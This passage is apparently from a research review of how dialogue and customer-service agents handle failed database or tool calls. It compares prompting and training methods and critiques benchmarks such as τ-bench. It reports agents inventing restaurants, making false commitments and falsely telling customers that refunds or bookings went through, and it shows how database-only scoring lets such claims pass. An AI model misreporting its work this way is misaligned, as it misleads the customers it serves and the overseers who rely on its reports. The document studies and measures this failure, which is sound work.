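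| Empty | 34.3% | 28% | 26.3% | 23.0% | 13% | 18.0% |
| Wrong domain | 47.8% | 30% | 20.8% | 31.0% | 23% | 17.0% |
| API error | 39.7% | 25% | 14.2% | 29.0% | 20% | 14.0% |

Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues call the wrong domain the hardest case, but this is true only of the plain prompt and the simple instruction. With the guided prompt, the empty result is the hardest in both corpora. The guided prompt was barely better than the simple instruction at handling empty results on MultiWOZ, and on SGD it was 5 points worse. One possible reason is that the right response to an empty result includes suggesting a different search, and a model offering alternatives may go on to name a specific one.

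The gain on wrong-domain results depends on the status field being correct. If the software can tell that a restaurant search returned hotels, it could repeat the search. The experiment also doesn't cover a more ordinary error, where the search returns a restaurant that doesn't fit the request, such as Espana for a user who wants somewhere cheap. A check on the domain would not flag that result.

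### Differences between models, and between raters

These are the MultiWOZ rates for each model, recalculated to cover only the 300 turns in which the database failed:

| Model | Plain prompt | Simple instruction | Guided prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% | 28% | 8% |
| Gemma-2 | 17% | 14% | 9% |
| Llama-3 | 38% | 25% | 22% |
| Mistral | 41% | 28% | 20% |
| Phi-3 | 59% | 41% | 47% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 38% | 29% | 18% |

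DeepSeek-R1 improved the most. Phi-3 did worse with the guided prompt than with the simple instruction, and on SGD the guided prompt was also worse than the plain prompt. A longer procedure seems to help only models that can follow it, so a developer would have to test the prompt on the model they plan to use.

One program searched the replies for phrases that indicated a hallucination, and another searched for keywords that indicated the right action. With the guided prompt, Llama-3 was scored as taking the right action in 99.8% of turns, yet it also invented something after 22% of failures. Many of its replies must therefore have done both. An example would be "Sorry, I couldn't find any cheap Spanish restaurants in the north, but Casa Pilar is very popular."

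Nine people also rated a sample of 60 replies to failed searches for false commitments, meaning claims of a booking, a confirmation or a specific database result that the database had not returned. In six of the replies, most raters found a false commitment. Four of these came from the plain prompt, two from the simple instruction and none from the guided prompt. The automatic check for false commitments looks only for booking language and flagged at most 1.2% of turns for any model and prompt, so it probably misses most of them.

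The raters found no false commitments among the 19 replies to empty results, although the program that looks for hallucinations had flagged between 13% and 34% of such replies, depending on the prompt and corpus. An invented restaurant should count as a specific database result, so the program may have flagged some harmless replies. The true rate for empty results may therefore be lower, but 60 rated replies are too few to settle this.

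The experiment stops after the model's first reply, so it doesn't show what happens when the user answers "Can you try again?" The models are also small and mostly date from 2024.

### How an error in one module reaches the next

In a working system, the model itself can cause an empty result. In *Exploring Hallucinations in Task-oriented Dialogue Systems with Narrow Domains*, Pan, Cadamuro and Groh had ChatGPT do the work of four modules on 500 MultiWOZ examples. Three people labelled each output, and the majority decided whether it contained a hallucination.

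| Module | What it produces | Hallucinated outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Domain detector | The type of request, such as restaurant or taxi | 6.0% |
| State tracker | The slot values for the query | 17.0% |
| Policy | The system's next action | 28.8% |
| Response generator | The wording of the reply | 17.6% |

The policy did worst. Pan and colleagues attribute this to its complex input, since an action has to agree with the conversation, the belief state and the retrieved records.

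Pan and colleagues made up a series of errors to illustrate how mistakes could spread through a dialogue system handling a request for a restaurant called Prezzo. If the domain detector chooses "hotel", the later modules receive the wrong instructions. If the state tracker records the name as "pizza restaurant", the search retrieves the wrong records or none. The policy could then place Prezzo in the east when its record lists it in the west, and the response generator could state that no such restaurant exists.

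Two of ChatGPT's real errors could start a similar chain. In one, a user asked for the address of Kettle's Yard, a museum in the west of Cambridge, and the state tracker entered "Kettles yard" as the area. A search for museums in an area with that name would find nothing, although the museum is in the database. In the other, a user wanted a moderately priced Middle Eastern restaurant in the east, and the database had none. The correct action was to say so and ask about other food, but ChatGPT's policy chose to recommend Middle Eastern food. A response generator that followed this action would have to offer a restaurant that didn't exist.

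Pan and colleagues scored the modules separately and did not measure how often one error led to another. If the errors were independent, all four modules would be right in

$$0.94 \times 0.83 \times 0.712 \times 0.824 \approx 0.46$$

or 46% of turns. The real figure could be higher, because errors may cluster in the difficult turns, or lower, because a wrong belief state makes the later jobs harder. ChatGPT has also improved a great deal since this test.

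Pan and colleagues trained a small classifier to catch such errors before they spread. On ChatGPT's real outputs, it was more accurate than a program that never reported a hallucination would have been for domains (95.9% against 94.0%), but slightly less accurate for belief states (82.7% against 83.0%), actions (70.1% against 71.2%) and responses (81.4% against 82.4%).

### Training a model to recover from failed calls

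Developers usually train tool-using models on successful runs, so the models get little practice with timeouts and malformed results. Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, addressed this by training on failures. They started with runs from ToolBench, an existing collection of tool-use examples, and inserted failures of seven types. They cut each run off at the failure, and GPT-5 wrote a continuation that dealt with it, for example by retrying, switching to another tool or stopping. This produced more than 50,000 examples, with a tag marking each recovery step. The training loss is

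$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary loss on successful runs and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the same loss applied only to the tokens after a recovery tag.

PALADIN also has a component that works outside training. When a call fails, it finds the most similar failure in a list of about 55 known ones and uses the recovery action stored with it. The guided prompt similarly matches a type of failure to an instruction.

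Vuddanti and colleagues counted how often a model claimed success after a failure. They compared PALADIN with several alternatives, including CRITIC, which corrects the model while it works instead of retraining it. Their version of CRITIC had access to recovery instructions 70% of the time. The table gives false claims of success as a share of failures, calculated from their published scores.

| Model | No extra training | Trained on successful runs | CRITIC | PALADIN without the lookup | Full PALADIN |
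|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 71.0% | 31.6% | 26.7% | 34.9% | 17.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 43.5% | 32.1% | 12.9% | 31.1% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 82.4% | 34.5% | 28.2% | 42.6% | 19.3% |
| AM-Thinking | 39.8% | 19.2% | 18.7% | 26.7% | 11.4% |

Full PALADIN did best with every model. Without the lookup, it made more false claims than CRITIC with all four models, and more than ordinary training on successful runs with three. The recovery training still taught the models something, since Gemma recovered from 61.4% of failures without the lookup, compared with 32.8% after training on successful runs. But for preventing false claims, instructions at the moment of failure seem to matter more than the extra loss, though the two together worked better than either alone.

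The size of these effects is uncertain. GPT-5 wrote the recovery examples, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the trained models may partly have learned to do what GPT-5 rewards. The paper also gives Gemma's task success as 78.4% in the main table but 87.4% in the text, and the text repeats several scores from the main test as results on errors the model had never seen.

It is also unclear whether this training would help with an empty search. Repeating the same search will return nothing again, so the model has to recognise that the tool worked and found no match. The preference pairs that Yin and colleagues used to discourage invented tools are closer to this case, because they rewarded a model for saying that it couldn't help.

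### Customer-service tests in late 2026

The strongest current models are far more capable than those in the database-failure experiments. Researchers usually test them as agents that talk to a simulated customer and change records through tools. The best-known test is τ-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced with tasks for an airline and an online shop. Its original scoring rule is

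$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and asks how much money two options would save. The agent must make exactly one change to the database, and the strings "54.04" and "41.64" must appear in its messages.

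This rule doesn't penalise extra claims the agent makes. An agent could process the return, give both amounts and promise a free gift that doesn't exist without losing a point. The rule is weakest when the database should stay unchanged, as when a customer asks for a refund that the company's policy forbids. An agent that does nothing and tells the customer the refund is on its way would pass, unless the task also requires a particular string.

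*J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) translates the current version of the test into Japanese, adapts it and fixes its faults. That version includes a third domain, telecom, in which the agent helps a customer fix a mobile phone. Claude Fable 5 completed 90.7% of the airline tasks, 84.5% of the retail tasks and 99.4% of the telecom tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 84.7%, 83.0% and 90.9%.

About 10% of the original airline and retail tasks were unsolvable or depended on chance, such as which of several payment cards the agent picked. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks in the first airline set. Yano and colleagues also found that the scoring software left out conversations in which the agent repeatedly sent an empty message. Counting these conversations as failures cut the airline score of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 93.3% to 28.7%,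 but made little difference to the strongest models.

Newer tests are harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduces τ-Banking, in which an agent has to find the bank's rules in about 700 documents before it can act on them. The best model completed 25.5% of the tasks in March 2026. By early December, Qwen3.8 Max had the top score, 51.3%, on the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, though the two set-ups may differ. Artificial Analysis also runs *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* and *AutomationBench-AA*, which test office work more broadly, including customer service.

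| Test | Best score | Model | What earns the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-Banking | 51.3% | Qwen3.8 Max | The correct final database |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA | 51.1% | Claude Fable 5 | The correct final databases |
| AutomationBench-AA | 79.3% | Gemini 4 Neon | The share of objectives completed, or zero if the agent breaks a rule |

AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit. On the original scoring, Gemini 4 Carbon has the best result on customer-support tasks, at 46%, according to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*.

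These scores mostly measure whether the agent took the right action, not whether it told the customer the truth. *Learning on the Job* (2026) notes that grading for 96 of the 97 banking tasks uses no language-model judge, only a comparison of databases. In some other benchmarks, such as the retail part of J-tau, a language model also judges the conversation. Comparing databases takes little compute and gives repeatable scores. It also catches an agent that falsely claims to have made a booking, as long as the task required that booking, but the agent gets the same zero as one that admitted it couldn't make the booking.

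### False claims in failed and successful conversations

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, separated those two kinds of failure. Advani studied 9,876 conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with models including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these conversations, 1,730 had failed. Advani used phrase patterns to sort the agents' closing messages into false claims of success ("your refund has been processed"), honest admissions and unclear cases.

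| Domain | Conversations | Failures | Failures with a false claim of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% |

Across all conversations, including successful ones, that amounts to about 10% in the airline and retail domains and 0.4% in telecom. In telecom, the simulated customer also has tools and can check whether the phone works. Advani suggests that this independent check discourages false claims, but the domains differ in other ways, and only telecom gives the customer tools.

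The patterns are applied only to the closing message, so they could also flag an agent that made the wrong change but reported it truthfully. A manual check of 200 conversations matched the labels 91.5% of the time. Some of the failures may also come from the faulty tasks that Yano and colleagues found.

Successful conversations can contain false statements as well. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined conversations that had passed τ-bench, with GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 as the agents. One of their checks, data faithfulness, is close to the definition of grounding for a booking system:

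$$I_{df} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if, at every turn } t, \text{ the data in the agent's message is in } O_{\leq t} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $O_{\leq t}$ is everything the tools have returned so far. A single invented price or confirmation number makes the whole conversation fail. A second check compares the actions the agent claims to have taken with its tool calls, and a third compares its statements about policy with the policy.

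Between 27% and 78% of the successes, depending on the model and domain, failed at least one of six checks. The checks cover forbidden actions, ignored preferences and unanswered questions as well as hallucinations, so this range is not a hallucination rate. Most of Mistral's violations were invented or distorted statements about data and policy, while GPT-5's were more varied.

The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-5 was the judge for most of these checks, including those on its own conversations, and language models can be poor judges. Advani asked five other models whether agents had completed their tasks. Even with the full task description, their best AUROC was 0.65 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and confident closing messages misled them. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83. GPT-5 may be a better judge than those five, and Cao and colleagues gave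 it the policy and the correct solution.

A few tests now directly score what the agent says. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes five tasks that resemble the empty and failed searches. In two, customers want confirmation that the company has received something they sent, but no file has arrived. In the third, a customer wants a delivery date that isn't in any record. In the fourth, a user says the finance department approved a refund by phone, but the approval isn't on record, so the agent must not confirm the refund. In the fifth, the agent gets access errors when it tries to post in a private message channel, and it has to report that the post failed instead of claiming success or posting elsewhere.

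A restaurant version of the test would need little more than the existing MultiWOZ table. The tester could delete every restaurant that fits a user's request, run the conversation, and fail any agent that still claims to have found a match.
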